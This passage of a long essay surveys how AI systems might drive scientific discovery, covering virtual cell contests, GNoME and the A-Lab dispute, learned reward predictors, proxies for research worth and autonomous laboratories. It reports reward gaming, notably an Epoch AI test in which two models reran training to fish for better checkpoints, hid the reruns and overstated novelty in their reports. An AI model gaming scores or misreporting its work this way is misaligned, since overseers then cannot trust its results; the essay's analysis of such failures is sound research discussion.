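The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run a public contest on this problem since 2025. In the first year, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost every model had a larger average error than a simple baseline, though there was clear progress on other scores. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that the company's entry, which used a type of model first published in 1970, finished 15th.

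Contestants also found that they could raise one of the scores by exaggerating their predictions. The blog post *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that random data, suitably transformed, sometimes outscored the top models. A program trained to maximize such a score would probably learn the same trick.

Arc Institute made its 2026 contest harder by asking for predictions in six cell lines, with no examples of how those cells respond to interference, and by using a wider set of scores (*The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The sequencing company Illumina (2026) won and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large dataset. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. This fits with *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* (Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues, 2026), which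 argues that these models fail mainly because their data cover too few biological situations, not because the models are too small.

General language models may be useful here too. Genentech (2026) tested predictions of which genes would matter most in 1,920 published gene-editing screens. General models did better than language models built for biology, but every method fell far short of the estimated performance limit.

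### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Researchers can check a learned model of materials against physics calculations before making a sample. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that worked this way and proposed 2.2 million crystals. A neural network predicted the energy of each candidate, which indicates whether the crystal would be stable. Quantum-mechanical calculations then checked the most promising candidates, and the network trained on the results before the next round. By the end, more than 80% of the structures it selected passed the check, up from less than 6% at the start. According to these calculations, about 380,000 of the crystals were stable enough not to break down into any other known or predicted material.

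GNoME learned to predict the calculation very well, but the calculation is itself a proxy. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed GNoME's proposals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

A related dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its software proposed recipes for crystals that calculations had predicted to be stable, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days (*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel inorganic materials*, 2023).

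In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The calculations had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random, which is called disorder. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

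The robots made samples, and many may have been close to their targets, but the problem was the claim that they were new. A search for new ordered crystals tends to pick out compounds that look new only because the calculation ignores disorder. Real experiments should have caught this, but the software that interpreted them also searched for the ordered structures. The K2 Team had found a similar fault in its generated science problems, where the reference solution and the verifier shared a mistake.

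### Generated video

Some learned simulators produce video instead of numbers. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in for a few minutes. Such scenes could give a laboratory robot varied practice at finding and handling equipment.

Learned video models are much less useful for predicting an experiment. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple laws. The models predicted motion well for speeds and sizes like those in training but failed outside that range, where they tended to imitate the nearest training example. Newer models may do better, but an experiment is often most valuable outside the familiar range. Video of a battery also doesn't show the ions moving, so a model could generate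 a realistic video of one without containing any information about the battery's conductivity.

### Why the best predictions are often wrong

All of these models have errors, and a generator that looks for promising experiments will tend to find them. Suppose a model predicts the conductivity of 1,000 candidate electrolytes. It is exactly right about 990 of them, the best of which reach 4 mS/cm. The other ten really conduct at 1 mS/cm, but the model predicts 6. Its average error over all the candidates is

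$$\frac{10\times 5}{1000}=0.05\ \text{mS/cm},$$

which looks excellent. A generator that picks the ten highest predictions will choose exactly the ten bad ones, where the error is 5 mS/cm, a hundred times the average. It will also miss the materials that really do reach 4. Searching more candidates wouldn't help if the same proportion had errors like this, because there would be more overrated materials to find.

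Training makes this worse, because the learner changes what it proposes to get higher predictions. Lin and colleagues measured the effect by training a second proposer without updating the predictor's records. The predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than chance.

One of the proposals that the predictor overrated changed how much text NanoChat processes between weight updates. The predictor estimated a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25 for the change, but the real reward was about −1.46. The share of the proposer's NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79%.

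### Real experiments as a correction

The most direct remedy is to run some of the experiments. Lin and colleagues began with 100 real records. They paused training three times to run the proposals with the highest predicted gains, which added another 100. The first batch included seven proposals with the harmful NanoChat change, and five of them made the model worse. With these results in its records, the predictor gave the change a reward of −1.66, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals fell to 8%. By the end of the longest run, the updated predictor still picked the better of two proposals 61% of the time, which is not very accurate but was enough to keep improving the proposer.

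The choice of experiments mattered as much as the number. When the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average improvement fell from 17.1 to 10.8. Part of the loss came from a single misleading result. A change to one family of models happened to work in the only task where they tried it, so the predictor began to reward it. It then appeared in 53% of the proposals for new tasks in that family, where it was harmful on average.

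Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, analyse the problem mathematically. They write a predicted reward as

$$\hat{r}=r+b+\xi,$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $b$ is a consistent error and $\xi$ is random noise that averages to zero. More training can't remove the harm from $b$, because the learner keeps moving toward whatever the model consistently overrates. The researchers therefore ran about 10% of the groups of attempts for real. They used the results to correct the predicted scores and gave real results more weight when the predictions were less reliable.

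The test used agents that enter machine-learning competitions, scored by their average percentile on the public leaderboards. An agent with nine billion parameters began at 9.6. Training only on predictions raised its score to 16.1, and training only on real results raised it to 18.8. The corrected mixture reached 21.6 with less than a third of the computing used to train on real results alone. Without the corrections, the same mixture reached only 16.8, so adding a few real results was not enough.

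### Estimating uncertainty

Another remedy is for the model to estimate how far off each prediction might be. Suppose the improvements that candidates really offer average zero, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the real improvement for a prediction of $x$ is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,x.$$

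Let $\tau=2$. Candidate A has a predicted improvement of 6 with high uncertainty ($\sigma=3$), so its estimate shrinks to about 1.8. Candidate B has a predicted improvement of 4 with $\sigma=0.5$, so its estimate shrinks only to about 3.8, and B is the better choice. The calculation takes almost no compute. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) recommends also sending uncertain cases to a real run or to a person.

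A learned model can replace the simulator only if its uncertainty estimates show where it is likely to be wrong. A calculation that ignores disorder can give a precise and consistent energy for a crystal that won't form in the predicted arrangement. The uncertainty estimate would probably be small, so nobody would check the prediction. Experiments on the highest-rated candidates can catch such errors, provided that the people interpreting the results don't also ignore disorder.

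### What the corrections would cost in a laboratory

Lin and colleagues' proposer had made about 24,600 proposals by the point at which they reported their main results. If each were an electrolyte sample that took a week, 100 laboratory stations would need almost five years to test them all, or about 25 weeks to test 10% of them. Lin and colleagues' own schedule of 100 initial experiments and three later batches of 31 to 38 would take four weeks. Making every sample three times, so that one bad pellet doesn't mislead the laboratory, would take less than two months.

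So the cost of real experiments may not be the main obstacle. Lin and colleagues needed only 200 because GPT-6 Sol had already learned a great deal about training language models and had each full recipe as input. An electrolyte recipe omits much that affects the result, such as how hard somebody pressed the pellet. Models of cells are still poor at identifying which genes will change. A laboratory with a predictor that weak would need far more than 200 experiments before the predictions were good enough to train on.

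## What can judge a research problem that has no known answer?

Judging research means deciding both whether an answer is right and whether the problem was worth posing. A laboratory could measure the conductivity of 200 nearly identical electrolytes, get every value right and learn almost nothing useful for building a battery. Asking whether conductivity or the interface now limits these batteries could be worthwhile even if the first few attempts to answer it fail.

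Simulators and research world models help check or predict answers, but a generator of research problems also needs a way to score the problems themselves. Nobody can measure scientific worth directly, so researchers have tried several proxies.

### The cost of checking an answer

The time it takes to check an answer varies enormously between fields.

| Check | Typical time | What a good result shows |
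|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Seconds | The proof is valid |
| Quantum-mechanical calculation for a material | Hours | The material is stable, according to a proxy |
| Training a small language model | Hours to days | A change to the recipe helped, by one measure |
| Making and measuring a material | Weeks to months | One sample behaved this way, if people interpret the data correctly |
| Clinical trial | Years | The treatment helped these patients |

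Bisht and colleagues argue that autonomous discovery gets harder as checking becomes slower and less complete, but they don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues rank checks by strength in eight tiers, from formal proof down to a model's own opinion. They also examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% came with any method for checking that a finding was new.

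When checking is slow, it is more important to judge in advance whether a problem is worth posing. Suppose that one in 100 of a generator's problems is worth posing. If a check takes ten seconds, one computer can get through 1,000 problems in under three hours, and the 990 poor ones waste little time. If each check takes a week in the laboratory, 100 stations need ten weeks for the same 1,000 problems and spend nearly all of that time on poor ones. Even with the fast check, somebody has to recognise the ten good problems.

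### Conjectures that a program poses for itself

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to let a program pose its own problems. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained a language model to act as both conjecturer and prover. The model writes new mathematical statements, often variants of known results, and tries to prove them. A proof assistant called Lean checks each attempt.

Dong and Ma's system trains a prover on its own correct proofs, and a conjecturer on those of its statements that the prover could barely prove. This pushes the conjecturer to write harder statements as the prover improves. Training on a fixed list of theorems often stalls early because the prover finds too few correct proofs of the hard ones to learn from, a problem this method avoids. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection, compared with 13.1% for the previous best result. It was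 much weaker on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, solving 8 of 644 with up to 3,200 attempts at each.

A proof assistant supplies nearly everything a curriculum generator needs. Each attempt takes little compute and starts afresh, and a proof that Lean accepts is a real proof, so there is no sim-to-real gap. But "only just provable" describes only a statement's difficulty, so a long, ugly statement that nobody would ever use can meet that criterion as well as a useful lemma can.

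*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a reward that takes some account of usefulness. It compares the change that training on a new conjecture would make to the prover with the change that training on a known theorem would make:

$$\text{reward}=\cos\left(g(\tilde{x}),\,g_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $g(\tilde{x})$ is the direction in which the new conjecture $\tilde{x}$ would move the prover's weights, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the direction for a verified proof of the known theorem. The reward is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The reward favours conjectures that are good practice for a list of 3,323 target theorems, so the choice of those theorems already determines what counts as important.

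*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes another system, which wrote and proved its own conjectures and rediscovered a research-level theorem. Its developers say the main remaining task is to produce deeper and more insightful conjectures.

AI has gone further when people supply the problem. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch produced advances in mathematics, but people had chosen the problems and written the evaluator, so the system never had to judge which problems were worth solving.

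A curriculum generator that used the learnability score would never choose a famous open conjecture, because the conjecture would score zero until the learner could sometimes prove it. At best, the generator could choose easier problems that lead toward the conjecture, and to do that it would need some indication that the conjecture was worth reaching.

### Predicted citations

The most obvious proxy for a paper's worth is how often other papers cite it. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, trained a neural network to predict this from a paper's title, abstract and date. They collected almost three million papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with the citations between them. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the network uses these to predict

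$$\ln(1+C_n),$$

where $C_n$ is the number of citations in the first $n$ years. The logarithm stops a few famous papers from dominating the training. Going from 0 to 9 citations counts as much as going from 9 to 99.

Citations are fairly predictable from a paper's text alone. For papers from early 2021, the rank correlation between predicted and actual five-year citations was 0.62. In a separate test on two-year citations, MIRAI scored 0.58, while GPT-4o, without special training for the task, scored 0.34.

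Li and Jacobson then used the predictions to choose research ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 combined an influential older paper with a promising new one and wrote 32 ideas, each as a title and abstract, and MIRAI picked the idea with the highest predicted impact. In 300 trials, GPT-5.4 judged MIRAI's pick better than an unselected idea 48% of the time and worse 36% of the time. It rated the picks 0.82 points higher for significance on a ten-point scale, but no higher for novelty or technical soundness.

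When Haiku chose the ideas instead of MIRAI, GPT-5.4 rated Haiku's picks above MIRAI's in 62% of comparisons and below them in 22%. MIRAI's own scores were higher for its picks in 96% of the same comparisons, as expected, because it had selected them for those scores. Nobody has yet carried out the ideas or waited to see which would attract citations. GPT-5.4 and Haiku may also agree partly because their developers trained them on similar text.

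Li and Jacobson limited each trial to 32 candidates partly because they expected selection from a larger pool to favor superficial features of the text. The same problem occurs when researchers choose the material for which a flawed model predicts the highest conductivity.

Even perfect predictions of citation counts would share the counts' faults. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citation counts also reflect author visibility, journal prestige and who knows whom. MIRAI isn't given authors' names, but it was trained on counts that include these effects. A paper on conductivity also has more potential citers than one on interfaces if more groups study conductivity, even if interfaces matter more for batteries.

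### Rubrics and personal taste

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should include. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies rubrics to research plans. A model receives a research goal and writes a plan. The plan should address the constraints and possible confounders, and explain how and why to do each step. A rubric for an electrolyte study might require measurements at several temperatures and a check that the pellets are dense enough.

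Grading research plans against a rubric is a sensible way to train a planner, and it needs no experiment. But the rubric takes the goal as given and assesses only the plan for reaching it. A thorough plan to raise conductivity can score full marks even if the real problem is at the interface. A rubric drawn from a published paper also tends to favour that paper's approach over a better one that its authors didn't consider.

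In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the taste of individual researchers. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, five for each of 400 real research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, then used it to train a small language model to write ideas that person would like.

The reward models put 77% and 80% of new pairs of ideas in the order preferred by the researcher whose ratings they were trained on. Training on the other researcher's ratings gave about 75%, so the two researchers' preferences had a lot in common. Training on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings gave 54% and 46%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The models trained on Haiku's ratings also received a literature review as input, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason to be wary of using one language model's preferences in place of a scientist's.

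A learner can exploit a reward model by writing more persuasively, so another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model rated it. The reward was the predicted rating minus penalties for problems such as false claims about earlier work, repackaged ideas, poor feasibility and excessive length.

The researchers compared the resulting ideas with GPT-4.1's without knowing which was which. One preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would favor the trained model at least 17 times in 30 about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Gu and colleagues also trained a version of the system on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings, removed parts of it, and had Terra judge the results. The full version won 69 of 76 comparisons against one without the quality penalties, and 51 of 76 against one without the learned taste. Ordinary checks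 for bad ideas therefore seem to have helped more than learning what the judge liked.

### Agreement with what a field does next

Another proxy is whether a model's proposals resemble the work that scientists go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, then compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026.

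A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and a second model judged whether the summaries matched. Rarer matches counted for more, so a shared research plan counted for more than a shared type of contribution. Zhong and colleagues set the human level by matching the 2026 papers against each other. On average, the agents' proposals reached 18% of that level. The proposals matched human papers far more often on problems than on approaches, although human papers also resemble each other more in their problems.

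A low match could mean that the agents had found good ideas that people missed. To check this, eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told their source. For expected success, they gave the proposals an average of 50 out of 100 and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, compared with 54 for those with one. The reviewers also marked 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so many of them could probably tell what they were rating.

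Using agreement with human ideas as a reward would still be risky. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall ratings, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had among the fewest matches, yet its average rating of 46.9 was close to the human papers' 49.5. A generator trained to maximise agreement might therefore learn to produce proposals like Scout's. It would also get no reward for proposing a good problem that the field had overlooked.

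Trehan and Chopra tested eight language models on a narrower choice between two next steps for a research project. Each of the 80 pairs combined a step recommended by the authors of one of 19 recent machine-learning papers with a plausible step from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choices. But choosing the step whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors' recommendation in 80% of pairs.

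It is unclear how much disagreeing with the authors should count against the models. In a small pilot, people who saw the pairs in one order chose the authors' step in only 61% of their answers, where chance would give 50%. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct. Authors often recommend what their own group can do next, and another direction might be just as good.

### What changed when experts tried the ideas

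All of these proxies judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how much that matters. They recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, each written by either another expert or a language model. They then compared reviewers' ratings of the completed work with the ratings of the original ideas.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

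| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI ideas had clearly lost their lead, but the final difference is too small to show that the human ideas were better.

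This is the strongest evidence here against rewarding a generator for ideas that look good. The reviewers of the original ideas had to guess whether the experiments would work, and they were too optimistic about the AI ideas. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn the same bias. Ratings of finished work are still a proxy for its value, but reviewers can take the results into account. Getting those ratings required dozens of experts to carry out whole projects, which could not be done at every step of curriculum generation.

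### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

A laboratory might hope to correct one model's bias by asking several models. Bisht and colleagues tested this in an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 102 papers, about half on AI for materials and half on biology. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. The researchers converted each hypothesis to a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction.

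For the materials papers, the similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between those from different providers. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. For materials, ten hypotheses from one model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6.

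Consulting more models added surprisingly little variety. But the comparison included only models, and ten human experts extending the same paper might converge too. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the models converge partly because they are trained to please human raters, who share the field's consensus. They worry that in electrolyte research, every model will recommend the familiar families of materials and laboratories will then spend their time on the same few candidates.

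Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers from across science. According to the figures Bisht and colleagues cite, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. The comparison alone can't show that AI caused all these differences, because productive scientists may also adopt new tools sooner.

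Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. AI works best on problems with plenty of data and a clear score, so people choose more of those problems. A generator rewarded for predicted citations could worsen the narrowing, since each new problem might score well while the field studied a narrower range of topics.

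### Can AI do research without a known method?

Two tests from 2026 gave agents open-ended research tasks in AI, where experiments are much faster than in a laboratory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

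On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and accounting for that, Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, scored better but still didn't match it.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of ten runs will on average beat the method's true score by about $1.5\sigma$. In their reports, the models barely mentioned the reruns and exaggerated how new their methods were. A proxy that judged only the reports would have rewarded both the inflated scores and the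 exaggerated novelty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a prediction model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

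The agents handled the engineering well, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They then dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had a reviewer, a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. The reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, which may have made it harder to see what needed changing.

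Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case its judgements could be used to train better researchers. But they caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

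Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the main tests. Choosing experiments for a given task is also a different skill, and on the TasteVal benchmark a newer model was already more efficient at it than human experts. But in both tests, people had posed the problem too.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. The one or two sentences that set the research area influenced what kind of research the agent did, so people still had some part in choosing the problem.

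### Using a proxy in a curriculum generator

A generator could multiply the learnability score by an estimate of worth, $\hat{w}$, between 0 and 1:

$$\text{priority}=p(1-p)\,\hat{w}.$$

Suppose the learner solves problem A half the time and the proxy rates its worth at 0.2, giving it a priority of 0.05. The learner solves problem B only 10% of the time, but its worth is 0.9, so its priority is 0.081 and the generator chooses it. A problem the learner never solves still has a priority of zero, however valuable it is.

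Even a mediocre proxy could help a generator choose research problems. Suppose predicted and real worth follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6. If the generator picks the highest-rated of 32 candidates, the real worth of its pick will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.1 for a perfect proxy and zero for a random choice. A proxy could also remove duplicates and plans that obviously can't work before a scientist looks at the rest.

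The calculation assumes the correlation holds for problems the generator invents. MIRAI's correlation of 0.62 comes from papers that people had already written and decided to post. The correlation is probably lower for machine-written abstracts, and lower still once a generator has been trained to raise the score. Gu and colleagues needed a rewriting step and several penalties to control this effect while training a small model.

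Lin and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained a model on predicted experimental results, and corrected it by running some of the experiments. Correcting a judge of scientific worth is much slower. A laboratory can find out in weeks that a predicted conductivity was wrong, but citation counts may take five years to collect, and even those may not show whether the problem was worth posing. In the meantime, the generator would keep using the uncorrected judge to choose problems for the learner to train on.

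## Can the real laboratory serve as the training environment?

In a few fields, robots can now run enough real experiments to train a model on the results. But so far, the AI systems that direct laboratories have mostly used the results to choose the next experiment, without updating their own weights.

### Periodic Labs

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME, founded the start-up Periodic Labs in 2025. a16z, one of its investors, sums up the plan in *Investing in Periodic Labs* as "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment". An AI would predict a material's properties, robots would make the material, and measurements would show whether the prediction was right. There would be no sim-to-real gap, because the AI would train in the real world.

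One company aims to use the real laboratory as a training environment. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company gives its goal as "to create an AI scientist" and calls autonomous laboratories central to its strategy. In these laboratories, software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them. The company expects them to produce data that exist nowhere else, including the results of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. It hopes to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures than today's.

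Cubuk started the company because theory and simulations are not enough for solid-state physics, according to Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*. In *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Fedus similarly argues that even a superintelligent system that had read everything would be left with several plausible hypotheses and would need an experiment to choose between them. The company still uses simulators to suggest which materials might be stable, and it began with materials partly because good simulators already exist for many of them.

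Periodic Labs released its first model, Neon, in September 2026. The company took a model with about a trillion parameters and trained it further on data from its own laboratory, so real experiments did change the weights. But Neon was trained to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which is still far from learning which experiments to run. The company reports that Neon interprets these patterns better than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that the company built. This skill is a useful place to start, since the dispute over the A-Lab was about software that misread such patterns.

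The A-Lab's experience and the widely differing conductivities that laboratories measured in the same powder suggest that you can make a material and still not know for certain whether your prediction was right. The a16z post also claims that you would know "definitively". Fedus seems more cautious, noting in the 机器之心 article that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that a phrase like "we synthesised this material" leaves out a huge number of choices. Periodic Labs therefore tries to record the hypothesis and the procedure along with each result. It briefly had scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

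### Choosing the most informative test

A curriculum generator finds suitable problems by trial and error. When an experiment takes a week, it makes more sense to work out beforehand which one would teach the most. A standard measure is **expected information gain**, the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment promises before anyone runs it:

$$\text{EIG}(e)=H(\theta)-\sum_{y}p(y\mid e)\,H(\theta\mid y,e).$$

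Here $\theta$ is the unknown answer, $y$ is a possible result of experiment $e$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

Suppose an electrolyte pellet conducts far worse than calculated, and there are eight equally likely explanations. The uncertainty is $\log_2 8=3$ bits. In four of the explanations the crystal has the wrong structure, and in the other four the structure is right but something else is wrong. If an X-ray test reliably distinguishes the two groups, four explanations will remain whatever the result. The uncertainty falls to 2 bits, so the test provides 1 bit of information.

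Pressing a new pellet harder would test only one explanation, that the first pellet was too loose. There is a one in eight chance that this settles the matter and a seven in eight chance that it leaves seven explanations, so the expected gain is

$$3-\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0+\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7\right)\approx 0.54\ \text{bits}.$$

The X-ray test is better unless it takes much longer. If it took two weeks and the new pellet took a day, the pellet would provide nearly eight times as much information per day.

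Three tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations would find the right one among eight. Lorup's ideal reasoner chose its experiments in much the same way. A curriculum generator, by contrast, might need ten attempts just to estimate how hard one problem is.

Expected information gain also handles noise better. A task that depends on luck can get the highest learnability score, but a test whose result is pure chance has an expected information gain of zero, because the result is equally random under every explanation. If the X-ray test gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, its gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, slightly less than the gain from pressing a new pellet. Finding the right explanation would then take at least six such tests on average, and some doubt would remain.

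As with the ideal reasoner, somebody still has to supply the list of explanations and predict what each test would show if each explanation were true. If the real cause isn't on the list, a series of well-chosen tests can make a scientist confident in the wrong one. The formula also gives a bit of information about an unimportant question the same value as a bit about an important one.

Curriculum generation therefore trains a learner that cannot yet do the task, whereas expected information gain helps a laboratory that already has a good model of its subject choose a few informative experiments.

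### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. The mixture is hard to improve by intuition because its many ingredients affect one another. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an effort to lower the cost per gram of one fluorescent protein. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The brighter a mixture glowed, the more protein it contained, so software could score it.

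GPT-5 designed whole plates at a time. Each plate had 384 tiny wells, which held four copies each of 78 mixtures, along with controls. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. After the mixtures had reacted, usually for about 20 hours, the laboratory measured their brightness and sent GPT-5 the results as a file. GPT-5 analysed the data, wrote notes on what it had found and designed more plates.

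Over six months, the project tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The six rounds of optimisation used 480 of the plates, and people made many changes during those rounds.

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Reformulated ingredients so that copies of a mixture gave more similar results |
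| 1 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more data and the paper with the best published recipe |
| 4 | 62 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric |

GPT-5 chose experiments for a problem that people had set. People also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes. Smith and colleagues compare the work to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, research that solves puzzles within an accepted framework.

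The largest improvement came in round 3, when so many things changed at once that nobody can say which mattered most. Before it had seen the published recipe, GPT-5 proposed several of the cheap ingredients that had made that recipe successful, so some of the good suggestions were clearly its own. But part of the saving probably came from the set-up, because cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both in every well. It is also hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning added, because no standard optimisation program was run on the same task for comparison.

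Smith and colleagues also had a second language model, acting as a principal investigator, score the designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike. This is limited evidence from a real laboratory that a model's rating of an experiment may not predict the result.

The researchers do not report training GPT-5's weights on the results. GPT-5 only read them, so a fresh copy of the model would have no information about the project unless someone gave it the files. *LabEvolver* (2026) similarly describes an agent that uses robots in a biology laboratory and keeps a record of its physical experience without any training. The paper suggests that such records could later help train research world models.

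### Is one mixture an attempt, or the whole project?

Smith and colleagues say the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. That depends on what the learner has to learn. If it only has to propose a good mixture, each mixture tested counts as one attempt. The laboratory tested about 200 a day, so in about two weeks it could have supplied as many attempts as Lorup's replication study used. At that rate, supplying enough attempts for one run of POET could take some 3,600 years.

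If the learner has to run a whole investigation and decide what to try next as results come in, each investigation counts as one attempt. The laboratory completed only one in six months, and nobody could repeat it exactly because people kept improving the ingredients.

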